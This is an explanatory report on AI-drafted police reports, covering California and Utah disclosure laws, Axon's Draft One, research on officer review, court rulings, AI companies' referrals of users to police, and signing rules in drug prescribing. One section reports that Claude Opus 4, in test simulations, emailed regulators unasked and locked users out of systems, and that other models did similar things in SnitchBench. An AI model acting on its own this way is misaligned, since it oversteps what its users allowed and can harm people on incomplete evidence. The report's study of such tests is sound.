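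Agencies don't have to keep every draft. *California Forces Police to Disclose AI-Written Reports*, an online article and one of several summaries that get details of the law wrong, states that departments must retain all drafts. The mistake may come from an earlier version of the bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as amended that March, would have required agencies to keep all drafts and the program to keep every change. It would also have required a log of who made the changes. The final law dropped all three requirements, so a police agency can comply without being able to show who changed a sentence or when.

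The rule on the status of drafts presumably stops a defence lawyer from presenting a mistake in the AI's draft as the officer's own statement. A lawyer who obtains the draft can still compare it with the final report, which is partly why EFF welcomed the law.

The signing officer must verify that the facts in the report are true, not merely that the report matches their memory. But the section doesn't define an electronic signature or require proof of identity, so a typed name may be enough. A committee analysis for the California Assembly warned that officers might trust AI too much and review its reports less critically, which a signature alone doesn't prevent.

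Axon's default acknowledgement doesn't match the California wording. It refers to the officer's recollection instead of having the officer verify that the facts are true, and it lacks the required disclosure sentence. A department can write its own acknowledgement and add its own text at the top or bottom of each draft. It has to do both to match the California wording, because Axon's default footer repeats the default acknowledgement even if the department has replaced it elsewhere. Officers can delete the footer before they submit the report.

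When a department uses another company's records system, the officer still signs by typing their name in Axon Evidence, and the signature goes into Axon's log. California requires the signature in the official report, so the officer will probably need to sign again in the other system after pasting the text. The second signature would be an improvement because it would cover a version closer to the one the department files.

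### Utah and other states

The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 180* requires a disclaimer on any police report that generative AI wrote wholly or partly. The author must also certify that they have read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. Utah acted before California, which Kiowa County Press describes as the second state to require police to disclose AI drafting, although Police1, a news site for police officers, called California the first.

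*Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)* took effect on 7 May 2025, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It requires agencies to adopt policies that specify which AI tools employees may use and for which tasks. The entry's summary includes no requirement to keep a first draft.

In Utah, the author signs to certify that the report was reviewed, while in California the officer also verifies that its facts are true and correct. An officer who read a report carefully but missed an error would have signed an accurate certification in Utah but an inaccurate one in California, though the officer may have been honest in both cases.

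As introduced, the Utah Legislature's 2026 bill *S.B. 205* would keep the certification and require agencies to post their AI policies online. Residents could read a department's policy, but the bill wouldn't help them find out what happened with a particular report.

Prosecutors can also set conditions on AI-drafted reports, because police need them to accept the reports. EFF quotes a memo in which prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse all police narratives produced with AI assistance. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, November 2026) describes an email that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, sent to police agencies about disclosing AI use.

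### What Axon has changed

Draft One can now keep the original draft. According to Axon's current guide, the feature dates from December 2025 and supports new laws on draft retention. It stores the version the officer sees before inserting it into the report. People with permission to generate reports can download the stored draft, and the log records each download and deletion. Axon still doesn't save the edited versions.

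The feature is off by default because Axon says departments should first update their policies and retention schedules, but a California department that forgets to turn it on would probably break the law. A department can also break the law by choosing the wrong deletion setting. One option deletes the draft from Axon Evidence when the department deletes the recordings behind it, which is too soon if the department keeps the report longer than the recordings. Axon advises such departments not to use this option.

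The stored version may not always be the "first draft", which California law defines as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". An officer may discard one draft, add details and insert a second. The law seems to require keeping the discarded draft, but Axon describes keeping the version that the officer reviewed before inserting it.

Keeping the first draft narrows down the source of an error but doesn't always identify it. Draft One works the officer's own notes into the narrative, but Axon doesn't store them, and the log shows only that the officer provided some. If the first draft says that the suspect carried a crowbar and nobody mentions one on the recording, the AI may have invented the crowbar, or the officer may have described it in the notes.

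The logs have improved too. They now record when Draft One produces a draft as well as when an officer requests one. A department can list all its officers' use of Draft One, including in Axon Records. Each signature entry contains the full text of the acknowledgement, which matters because departments can reword it. However, the log entries that Axon describes don't include the report text that the officer signed for.

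### Which parts of an authenticated approval are present?

Draft One's workflow has most of the features that help an officer review a report, but lacks those that would prove who signed it and exactly what they signed.

| Part | In Axon Records | With another company's records system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate before filing | Present: the officer must sign before submitting | Partial: the officer can copy half the draft without signing |
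| Full text on screen | Present | Present until the officer copies the text |
| Source material for checking | Partial: some roles can't play recordings | Partial: some roles can't play recordings |
| Authorisation | Present: administrators control who may generate drafts | Partial: Axon controls drafting, and the other system controls filing |
| Sign-off | Present | Present, but in Axon's log instead of the filed report |
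| Authentication for this approval | Missing: only the login | Missing: only the login |
| Binding to the exact text | Missing: Axon describes no signature computed from the text | Missing: the text can change after the officer signs |
| Second person's approval | Partial: a supervisor reviews the report, but Axon describes no fresh authentication | Depends on the other system |
| Audit trail | Partial: requests, signatures and, if the department chooses, the original draft, but not the edits | Partial: the same, and nothing about changes after pasting |

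A department could add the two missing parts without replacing Draft One. The department's records system could display the final report at submission and prompt the officer for a passkey signature computed from that text. If a supervisor sent the report back for changes, the officer would need to sign the new version.

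## Have officers' signatures made AI-drafted reports reliable?

Nobody knows yet, because no published study appears to have counted the errors that remain in AI-drafted police reports after officers sign them. Researchers have instead timed officers as they write, asked supervisors to grade finished reports, and tested how a faulty draft affects people's memory. The results give some reason to doubt that officers catch most errors before signing, and some prosecutors and an Arizona court commissioner have acted on similar doubts.

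To count the errors properly, researchers would have to compare each signed report with the recording and other evidence from the scene. They would also need a comparison group of reports that officers wrote themselves, because those contain mistakes too. Fair and Just Prosecution, an organisation that works with reform-minded American prosecutors, argues in its brief *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) that without public test results, even the officers who use a tool can't judge how well it works.

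### What supervisors noticed

The closest thing to a count is a 2026 experiment by the criminologist Ian Adams, a former police officer, and other researchers. They gave 80 reports to 92 police supervisors, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, officers had drafted 20 of the 80 with Draft One. The supervisors didn't know which, and their guesses were no more accurate than a coin flip.

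The supervisors rated the AI-drafted reports lower on accuracy. Adams estimates that the difference would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ, and the supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, which matches earlier estimates of first-attempt approval rates.

The supervisors who rated these reports weren't at the scene, so their ratings measure how accurate a report seemed. The statistical evidence is also modest. Accuracy was one of six qualities they rated, and the difference had a p-value of 0.038. If AI had no effect on any of the six and the ratings were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong. All six estimates were worse for AI, which is less likely to be chance, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several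 qualities at once, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The reports also came from a randomised trial, probably the 2024 trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, so the results may not apply to current software.

The approval rates matter more here because a supervisor's review is the last check before many reports become official. The supervisors withheld approval from nearly four in five reports, so they weren't approving them automatically. Yet they approved AI-drafted reports as often as the others, despite rating them less accurate and less complete. The lower rating for completeness makes sense because the program works from the words on a recording and not the video. With only 20 AI-drafted reports, the experiment could have missed a small difference in approval. Even so, a department shouldn't assume that sergeants will catch what officers miss.

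Axon has published its own comparison of narratives written with and without Draft One. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) summarises the findings as better terminology and coherence, with similar completeness, neutrality and objectivity, and calls for independent verification. A report can score well on all of these and still contain a false statement, which good prose may make harder to notice. In RTI International's podcast discussion *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), data scientist Anthony Berghammer worries that officers will skim a draft because it reads better than anything they could write.

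### Did officers spend the time checking?

The Manchester trial measured how quickly officers wrote reports, not how accurate the reports were. In 2024, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 43 patrol officers to write reports as usual and 42 to use Draft One, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They timed 755 reports from when an officer opened a new report to when he or she submitted it for review.

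Draft One made no significant difference to the time spent on reports. The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a 95% confidence interval from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. A few very long reports cause most of that uncertainty. When the researchers used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, the estimated saving was 2%, with an interval of roughly 20% in either direction. The 82% saving reported by an officer Axon had quoted is far outside that range. A second analysis, covering 6,084 reports over a year, also found no significant effect.

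Other results from 2024 are less rigorous and mixed. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, averaged 8 minutes per report with Draft One and 23 minutes without it. Officers may have used Draft One for simpler calls, which could explain part of the difference. Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024) describes a three-month trial that did not produce the significant time savings the department had hoped for. According to EFF, Anchorage's deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time saved in writing them.

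Manchester officers also spent significant time removing irrelevant material, correcting inaccuracies and adding important facts that the program had left out, according to a Forbes passage that Techdirt quotes. This shows that officers caught some errors, but not how many they missed. The trial also didn't time the checking separately. Besides the narrative, a report involves a good deal of data entry, such as a record for every witness and every item of property, so writing the narrative faster might barely change the total time.

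The findings still point to a conflict for departments that buy these tools to save time, because careful review uses up some of the time that drafting saves. A department that reports a very large saving should find out whether its officers are still checking the drafts. Asking them may not be enough, because officers could misjudge how carefully they review, just as some have misjudged how much time they save. In the RTI discussion, Adams says that about half of the officers who used Draft One in Manchester believed it had saved them time, although the data showed no saving.

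### A frog and an absent officer

The best-known mistake in an AI-drafted police report comes from Heber City, Utah, where the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A police sergeant told a local television station, in remarks that Techdirt reproduces, that the software had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The sergeant added, "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports."

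This account doesn't establish who caught the mistake, or when. The officer might have noticed it in the draft, or a supervisor might have noticed it after the officer signed. Unless the officer caught the mistake before signing, the story doesn't support the conclusion that human review works.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, encountered an AI-drafted report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. Chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark called it an "otherwise excellent report" in a memo of 25 September 2024, quoted in Newstalk 870's *King County Prosecutor Won't Accept A.I. Written Police Reports*. A reader can reject a sentence about an officer becoming a frog without any evidence, but this kind of mistake is much more dangerous because it looks plausible. To catch it, the signing officer would have to remember who was there or check the dispatch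 records, and a supervisor reading only the report would have little reason to check.

Prosecutors had seen this report, so the officer and a supervisor may both have reviewed it and missed the error. The report could also have been an unsigned sample.

Errors in names and numbers are also easy to miss. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers testing Form One, an Axon program that fills in fields on police forms, complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when people stated them clearly on the recording. Axon said the department had early access to the product, so a later version may do better. A plate with one wrong digit looks like a correct one, so only someone who checks it against the recording or the vehicle record will find the error.

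Draft One's optional test sentences, such as the one about squirrel spies, are more like the obvious error about the frog than the plausible one about the absent officer. A more useful test would insert a wrong street name or an extra witness, but a department would then have to make sure that no planted error ended up in a filed report.

### Can a draft change what the officer remembers?

The ACLU argues that reading an AI-written account can contaminate an officer's memory, a problem it considers "not even theoretically solvable". This objection would apply even if drafts contained very few errors.

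A police report is useful partly because it records what the officer remembers, separately from what the camera recorded. Suppose a draft of the burglary report says that the suspect ran towards the car park, and the officer only vaguely remembers the direction. After reading the draft, the officer may sincerely remember the car park. The officer can then honestly sign Draft One's default acknowledgement that the text matches their recollection, but the signature adds no independent support for the statement because the draft helped create that recollection.

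A better model would cause fewer false memories, but the court still wouldn't have the officer's own account, separate from the AI's draft. That is presumably why the ACLU thinks no technical improvement can solve the problem.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether errors in a draft affect memory. They had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details, and then took memory tests. The false details significantly impaired their memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

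The researchers also tried two safeguards: actively looking for errors and watching body-camera footage. The article describes both as largely effective. In a May 2026 conference poster, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues describe the protection as partial.

It is hard to know how well this transfers to police work. Unlike the participants, who read about an incident, an officer experiences it directly and can have a draft minutes later, when the memory is fresher. But an officer who attends several similar calls in a shift might be more easily misled about which detail belongs to which call.

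Police and vendors reply that the officer is still in charge of the text. Raul Garcia, who represents Arizona's state police, told ABC News that a trooper "remains the author of the report" and must check the draft against camera footage and other evidence before submitting it. Axon relies on features that make officers fill gaps, edit the draft and confirm that it is accurate.

These are good answers to the problem of false details, and Spearing's results partly support them. They don't fully answer the ACLU's objection, because an officer who corrects a draft by watching the footage ends up remembering the footage. In the RTI International discussion, Adams suggests a different order of work. The officer first writes rough notes or dictates an account, the AI turns this into clear prose, and the officer then edits every sentence. If the department kept the original notes, a court would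 have an account that the AI had not influenced. This process would take up some of the time that departments were hoping to save.

### How prosecutors have responded

King County's prosecutors refused AI-assisted narratives in the September 2024 memo. Fair and Just Prosecution describes the office as the first in the country to do so publicly. Clark wrote that the office hoped to rely on such reports in the near future, but the refusal was still in place when Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* came out in April 2025, and the office doesn't appear to have announced a change since. Its spokesperson, Casey McNerthney, says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* that "we need every report to be written by a human" so that cases hold up in court.

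A refusal like this depends on officers disclosing their use of AI, since experienced supervisors can't detect it from the text. In Seattle, a police sergeant acknowledged using AI after a complaint accused the sergeant of using ChatGPT and other tools to help write internal reports. Prosecutors who receive thousands of reports can't count on complaints to reveal every use of AI.

Others have urged caution without refusing the reports. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reported on 16 September that a small but growing number of Michigan departments were using AI drafting tools, and that the prosecutor of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, was warning them to "be cautious". Each department can still decide to use the tools, so prosecutors may still have to defend the reports in court.

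### Two cases in Maricopa County

In November 2026, the question came up in a courtroom in Maricopa County, Arizona. When police arrest someone there, a judge or court commissioner must decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. The officer's written account may be almost the only evidence at that stage.

In the first case, a state trooper arrested a driver on 29 October. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a speed of 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that Truleo, a rival of Draft One, had helped generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations and recollections.

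Commissioner Daniel Fenzel ruled that the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, and so couldn't determine probable cause. Fenzel released the driver but said the case could still go forward. The driver then missed a court date on 12 November, according to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026).

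Henderson also quotes Fenzel's examples of what AI might have written, which include the "signature of affiant officer" and the officer's observations. A signature made with the trooper's passkey would have dealt with the doubt about the signature but not the doubt about the observations, because a person can sign a text that they didn't write.

The argument for Fenzel's ruling is that a signature is persuasive only if the signer probably checked the text, and the court had no evidence that the trooper had. Garcia's statement describes a thorough review policy, but the notice on the report didn't mention a review. One can argue that authorship shouldn't matter and the trooper's signature should have been enough, since witnesses routinely sign statements that lawyers have drafted, and courts accept these because the witness vouches for the facts.

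The second case began with a domestic disturbance call in Gilbert on 12 November. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that police booked a woman for felony aggravated assault and two misdemeanours, disorderly conduct and criminal damage. The officer acknowledged using Draft One and said they had reviewed and edited the report and believed it matched their recollection.

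Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony because there was too little information about whether the alleged victim had reasonably feared immediate injury. According to the narrative, the woman made no specific threats and didn't move towards the alleged victim. Fenzel didn't cite the use of AI as a reason for this finding. Fenzel did find probable cause for the misdemeanours, but noted that the evidence carried limited weight because the officer had given little information about how much AI had contributed.

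The same commissioner treated AI use as decisive in one case and as a reason for caution in the other. The Gilbert officer's statement about reviewing the report may have helped, though Fenzel's quoted reasons don't mention it. These are early rulings, and other courts don't have to follow them.

In the email that Grigg reported, the county attorney's office provided a model disclosure. The email is dated 10 November, before the Gilbert arrest, and in it the office admits that prosecutors don't yet know what judges expect. In the suggested wording, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

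This wording could suit an officer who writes a full account and asks an AI to tidy it up, but Draft One is usually used to select facts from a recording and write the first narrative. An officer who copied the wording into a Draft One report could be signing an inaccurate statement about how it was written, and a defence lawyer could use that to attack the rest of the report. The wording also gives Fenzel little of the missing information, because it would be identical in every report. A more informative notice would state what material the AI received, which parts it drafted and what the officer checked them against.

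### What cross-examination needs

Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports are often the only official account of an incident, and that they influence pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. If a case does reach trial, the defence can question the officer who signed the report.

That officer has to be able to explain both the incident and the review. In the RTI International discussion, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Virginia, says the worst outcome would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it." Quinn and Adams both think the risk is higher when officers review reports instead of writing them, because writing about an event fixes it in memory and a trial may come a year or more later.

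Resch, in *Generative Suspicion*, an article for defence lawyers that draws on Ferguson's work, lists questions to ask the officer and records to demand from the department. The questions are much more useful if a record exists to test the answers:

| Question for the officer | Record that could test the answer |
| --- | --- |
| What did you check the draft against? | A log of when the officer played the recording |
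| How long did the review take? | The times of the draft, the playback and the signature |
| What did you correct, and why? | The first draft, the later edits and the final version |
| Where did this detail come from? | The transcript, the officer's own notes and the instructions given to the AI |
| Is this the text you signed? | A signature computed from the text |

Draft One can keep only some of these records. Adams points out that vendors also add their own hidden instructions to each request and treat them as trade secrets, so an officer may be unable to explain why the program produced a particular word. If a witness said that a man "came at" her and the word in the report is "attacked", the defence will want to know whether the officer or the software changed it.

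Resch argues that if an officer can't explain how they reviewed the report, the credibility of both the officer and the report collapses. That goes too far when a recording confirms the disputed statement. The argument is more convincing for details a microphone can't capture, such as a smell or a gesture, because the court has only the officer's word for them.

Most defendants never get to ask these questions. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, more than 95% of criminal cases in the United States end in plea bargains, and many of them are minor cases in which perhaps nobody but the officer looks closely at the report. For those defendants, the officer's review before signing may be the only time anyone compares the draft with what happened.

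## Who should approve when an AI system would report someone to the police?

AI companies monitor their users' conversations and report a few of them to the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI made more than 200 of these reports, which it calls referrals, between July and September 2026. An AI agent might also contact the police itself, or file a crime report for a victim.

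A company employee who approves a referral to the police has only a conversation to go on, whereas an officer who signs a burglary report has usually been to the scene. The user knows best what the conversation meant but, as the suspect, can't be the one who approves the referral.

### How a conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes four stages:

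1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and flag possible violations of the company's rules.

2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. A serious violation leads to a ban.

3. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

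4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The last step is an approval gate, but the post doesn't specify who decides, how many people must agree or how quickly they must act. Users can appeal a ban, but the post mentions no appeal against a referral. An appeal before the referral would warn the suspect, which could defeat the referral's purpose.

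An AI system's report could also go to someone other than the police. OpenAI said in its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

Reviewers may also have too much to read, and their approval is too late if they reach the request after the attack. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

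Reports of child sexual exploitation are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for them, in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, so they have much less discretion than with a threat of violence.

### The warning that OpenAI didn't pass on

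In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The shooter then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

The first stages of OpenAI's process had worked. The shooter had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, an automated system flagged the account, and people reviewed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police.

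Accounts differ on who refused. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes the decision to the group of employees, and The Decoder to management. According to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026), British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership rejected it. No court has tested that claim, but if it is true, the people who had studied the conversation lacked the authority to act on it.

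OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The company had also worried about referring too many people. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by an American law firm critical of the decision, cites OpenAI's statement that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person.

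OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find an imminent risk. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and a review of the thresholds its automated systems use.

According to the letter, outside experts began helping to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any re-examination of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A company that loosens its criteria should probably review its recent decisions not to report users, since some of those users may still be planning an attack.

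The ban didn't end the shooter's use of ChatGPT either. OpenAI found a second account only after the shooter's name became public. Banning someone protects the company's service, but it doesn't warn anyone outside the company, and it can make the user harder to monitor.

Many people write about violence and never commit any, which is easy to forget when judging the refusal in hindsight. Outsiders can't assess what the reviewers saw because nobody has published the conversations. British Columbia says OpenAI refused to provide them. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press (2026). The province's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report. The government would then set the criteria instead of the company, though a reviewer would still have to apply them.

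### What happens after a referral

Some referrals have led to convictions. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted local investigators, and they arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report (Park, 2026). He had also told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. A conversation can therefore contain both a real threat and false details.

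In another case, the Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody, and his guilt is still in dispute. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The replies could matter a great deal because they might show, for example, that the user was writing fiction or that the model had encouraged him.

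Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also refers users to the police. In September, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. An automated system flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company contacted the police. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), she later said she used AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge against her.

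A month earlier, on a Friday afternoon, a user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The user said that he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him by 4 September. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a blog post, describes the case and objects that Anthropic publishes neither its threshold for reporting nor its time limits. The objection seems fair, because more than three days is a long wait if the threat was imminent, and if it wasn't, the public can't tell which standard the company applied.

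OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals doesn't help much with this question. Rijo notes that the company didn't disclose how many led to arrests or how many conversations its reviewers considered. OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to including those numbers. To estimate how often reviewers make the wrong decision, outsiders would need to know what the police found after each referral and how many people attacked someone after reviewers had decided not to refer them.

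### Models that contact the authorities themselves

An agent that can send email could bypass the company's reviewers. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports that this happened in simulations. In one, the model worked for a fictional drug company, with instructions to act boldly in support of its values and follow its conscience. It found evidence of falsified trial data and emailed government regulators, although nobody had asked it to. In other tests, it locked users out of their systems.

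The scenarios were artificial, and the instructions encouraged bold action. Like Claude, models from several other companies reported fictional wrongdoing in SnitchBench, a similar test that the software developer Theo Browne built in 2025.

A model deciding whether to report someone to the police may have only part of the evidence. A file that looks like proof of fraud could be a training exercise, or an attacker could have planted it to get an innocent person investigated. Anthropic warned in the system card that such reports could misfire when the model has incomplete or misleading information.

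Developers now tell their models not to report people to the police. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that reporting severe misconduct without authorisation could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to rule it out for now because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no established way to handle such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models, tells them not to enforce law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

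One objection is that a model that doesn't report crimes could let a preventable one happen. This is less worrying for a model like ChatGPT, because the company's own monitoring can still flag the conversation. It is more serious for a model that someone downloads and runs privately, since no reviewer will see what it is asked to do. But nobody is there to correct a privately run model's mistakes either, so letting it call the police without human approval would remove the only check on it.

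Because a model may not follow these rules, the program around it should hold any message to the police until a person approves it. A company that uses agents could send these messages to its legal or compliance staff for approval, with a second route for cases where those staff are suspects.

### When a victim's agent files the report

The right approver is easier to identify when the agent acts for the victim. If someone finds their bicycle missing and asks an agent to report it, only they can confirm when they last saw it and whether they lent it to a friend.

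Many American police departments accept online reports of minor crimes, usually only when there is no known suspect. People filing a report enter their name and contact details and see a warning that making a false report is a crime. They get a tracking number, and police staff review the report before accepting it. These checks rarely prove identity, and an AI agent that can read a person's inbox could pass an email check.

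Some police forces also use AI to talk to the public. In late 2025, Thames Valley Police and the neighbouring Hampshire force launched Bobbi, an assistant for non-emergency questions. It transfers people to a human operator if it can't answer or they ask for one. The operator can question the person directly, but a transfer doesn't confirm that the person has read and agreed to a written account.

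Laws against false reports mostly punish people who lie, and a careless approver usually hasn't lied. Section 148.5 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to report an offence to the police "knowing the report to be false". England's offence of wasting police time also requires a knowingly false report. If an AI agent filling in a crime report adds a broken lock that the victim never mentioned, and the victim approves the report without reading it, the victim probably hasn't committed either offence, and the agent can't be prosecuted.

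A sworn statement can carry more risk than an unsworn one. California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement that a person doesn't know to be true the same as one they know to be false. A victim who signs under penalty of perjury therefore has a stronger reason to read the agent's text, although an honest mistake still isn't perjury.

A police force could make the confirmation more useful by showing the final report on the force's own website, outside the agent's control. The person would confirm what they saw, mark what somebody else told them, and delete anything the agent had guessed. A record of this step would also make it harder for someone who lied to blame the agent later.

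### Comparing the two errors

A false referral can send armed officers to the home of someone who was joking or writing a novel, while a missed warning can lead to deaths. Adding a second approver reduces false referrals but increases missed warnings if both must agree, and does the opposite if either can act alone.

As an illustration, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged conversations, 10 of which contain real plans for violence. Each reviewer refers 90% of the real plans and 1% of the harmless conversations, and two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

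| Who must approve | Real plans referred, out of 10 | Harmless users referred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 9 | About 100 |
| Both of two reviewers | 8.1 | About 1 |
| Either of two reviewers | 9.9 | About 199 |

Because real plans are so rare, about 11 in 12 referrals concern harmless users even when one fairly accurate reviewer decides. Compared with one reviewer, requiring two to agree refers about 99 fewer harmless users but misses 0.9 more real plans. Requiring agreement is therefore better if missing a plan is less than about 110 times as bad as a false referral. Above that ratio, letting either reviewer refer is better. Ignoring the second reviewer's time, leaving the decision to one person is never the best choice in this example.

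Real reviewers aren't independent, since a convincing joke is likely to fool both, so the second reviewer would change fewer decisions in either direction. The ratio also depends on what the police do. A phone call or a quiet check of gun records harms an innocent person much less than a raid, so companies can justify referring more cases to a force that responds carefully.

The example supports letting any trained reviewer refer a specific threat to someone's life immediately, at any hour, with a second person checking the referral afterwards and sending any corrections to the police. Managers could add information but shouldn't be able to block the referral alone. If a statement is vague or old, two people should agree before referring it, and they have time to ask an expert. In both cases, a decision not to refer needs a named approver and a recorded reason, because its consequences can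 be as serious as those of a referral.

The reviewer should authenticate for each referral and approve the exact material sent, including the model's replies. The police also need to know that the referral came from the company, since a forged one would be an easy way to send officers to an enemy's house. Direct contacts like those OpenAI promised Canada could help. Neither measure identifies who typed the threat, and an account may be shared or stolen, so the police have to establish that separately before they treat the account's owner as the author.

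A victim's report needs different rules. Nobody should have to find a passkey before calling for help in an emergency, and people who fear retaliation need a way to report anonymously. The police can treat an anonymous tip as a lead to check. Stronger proof of identity makes sense when a report accuses a named person and the police intend to rely on it as the victim's own statement.

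## What do signing rules in medicine, finance and the courts show?

Long before AI could draft documents, doctors, mortgage companies and lawyers were signing ones that other people had prepared. Their experience helps with two questions about an officer who signs an AI-drafted burglary report. Does the signature prove who signed, and does having to sign make the officer check the report? American drug regulations deal with the first question thoroughly. Signing rules have a much worse record of making people check, and in several of the best-known failures the signatures were genuine.

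### Prescriptions for controlled drugs

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has strict rules for electronic prescriptions of controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants. They date from 2010 and form Part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. One threat they address is a thief, or a clinic employee, who uses a doctor's account to order oxycodone. A prescription goes through six steps:

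1. Identity proofing. A doctor in private practice gets a two-factor credential from an approved outside provider, which first checks who the doctor is. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, has the section on credentials. Hospitals may check their own doctors.

2. Permission to sign. Two people have to act together to give someone signing rights in the software, so an office manager can't add a signer alone.

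3. Preparation. A nurse or another member of staff may enter the details.

4. Review. The software shows the prescriber the date, the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions, any refills and the prescriber's own details. The prescriber marks each prescription as ready.

5. Signing. With those details still on the screen, the software displays a statement that by completing two-factor authentication "you are legally signing the prescription(s)". The prescriber then authenticates, and this act is the signature.

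6. Sealing. The software digitally signs the record and stores it. If anyone later changes the required information, the prescription is cancelled.

eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers the software in *Electronic prescription application requirements* and the fifth step in *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*. The two factors can be any two of a password, a fingerprint or similar biometric, and a physical token. A token must be separate from the computer the doctor is using, according to LegalFix's *Additional requirements for two-factor authentication*.

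The regulations call the staff member in step 3 the doctor's "agent", meaning a person. If that person makes a mistake and the doctor signs, the doctor is responsible. The sections on signing don't mention AI. An AI system could presumably fill in the same fields as a nurse, but it couldn't sign, because only the named prescriber may complete the authentication and the software must not send an unsigned prescription.

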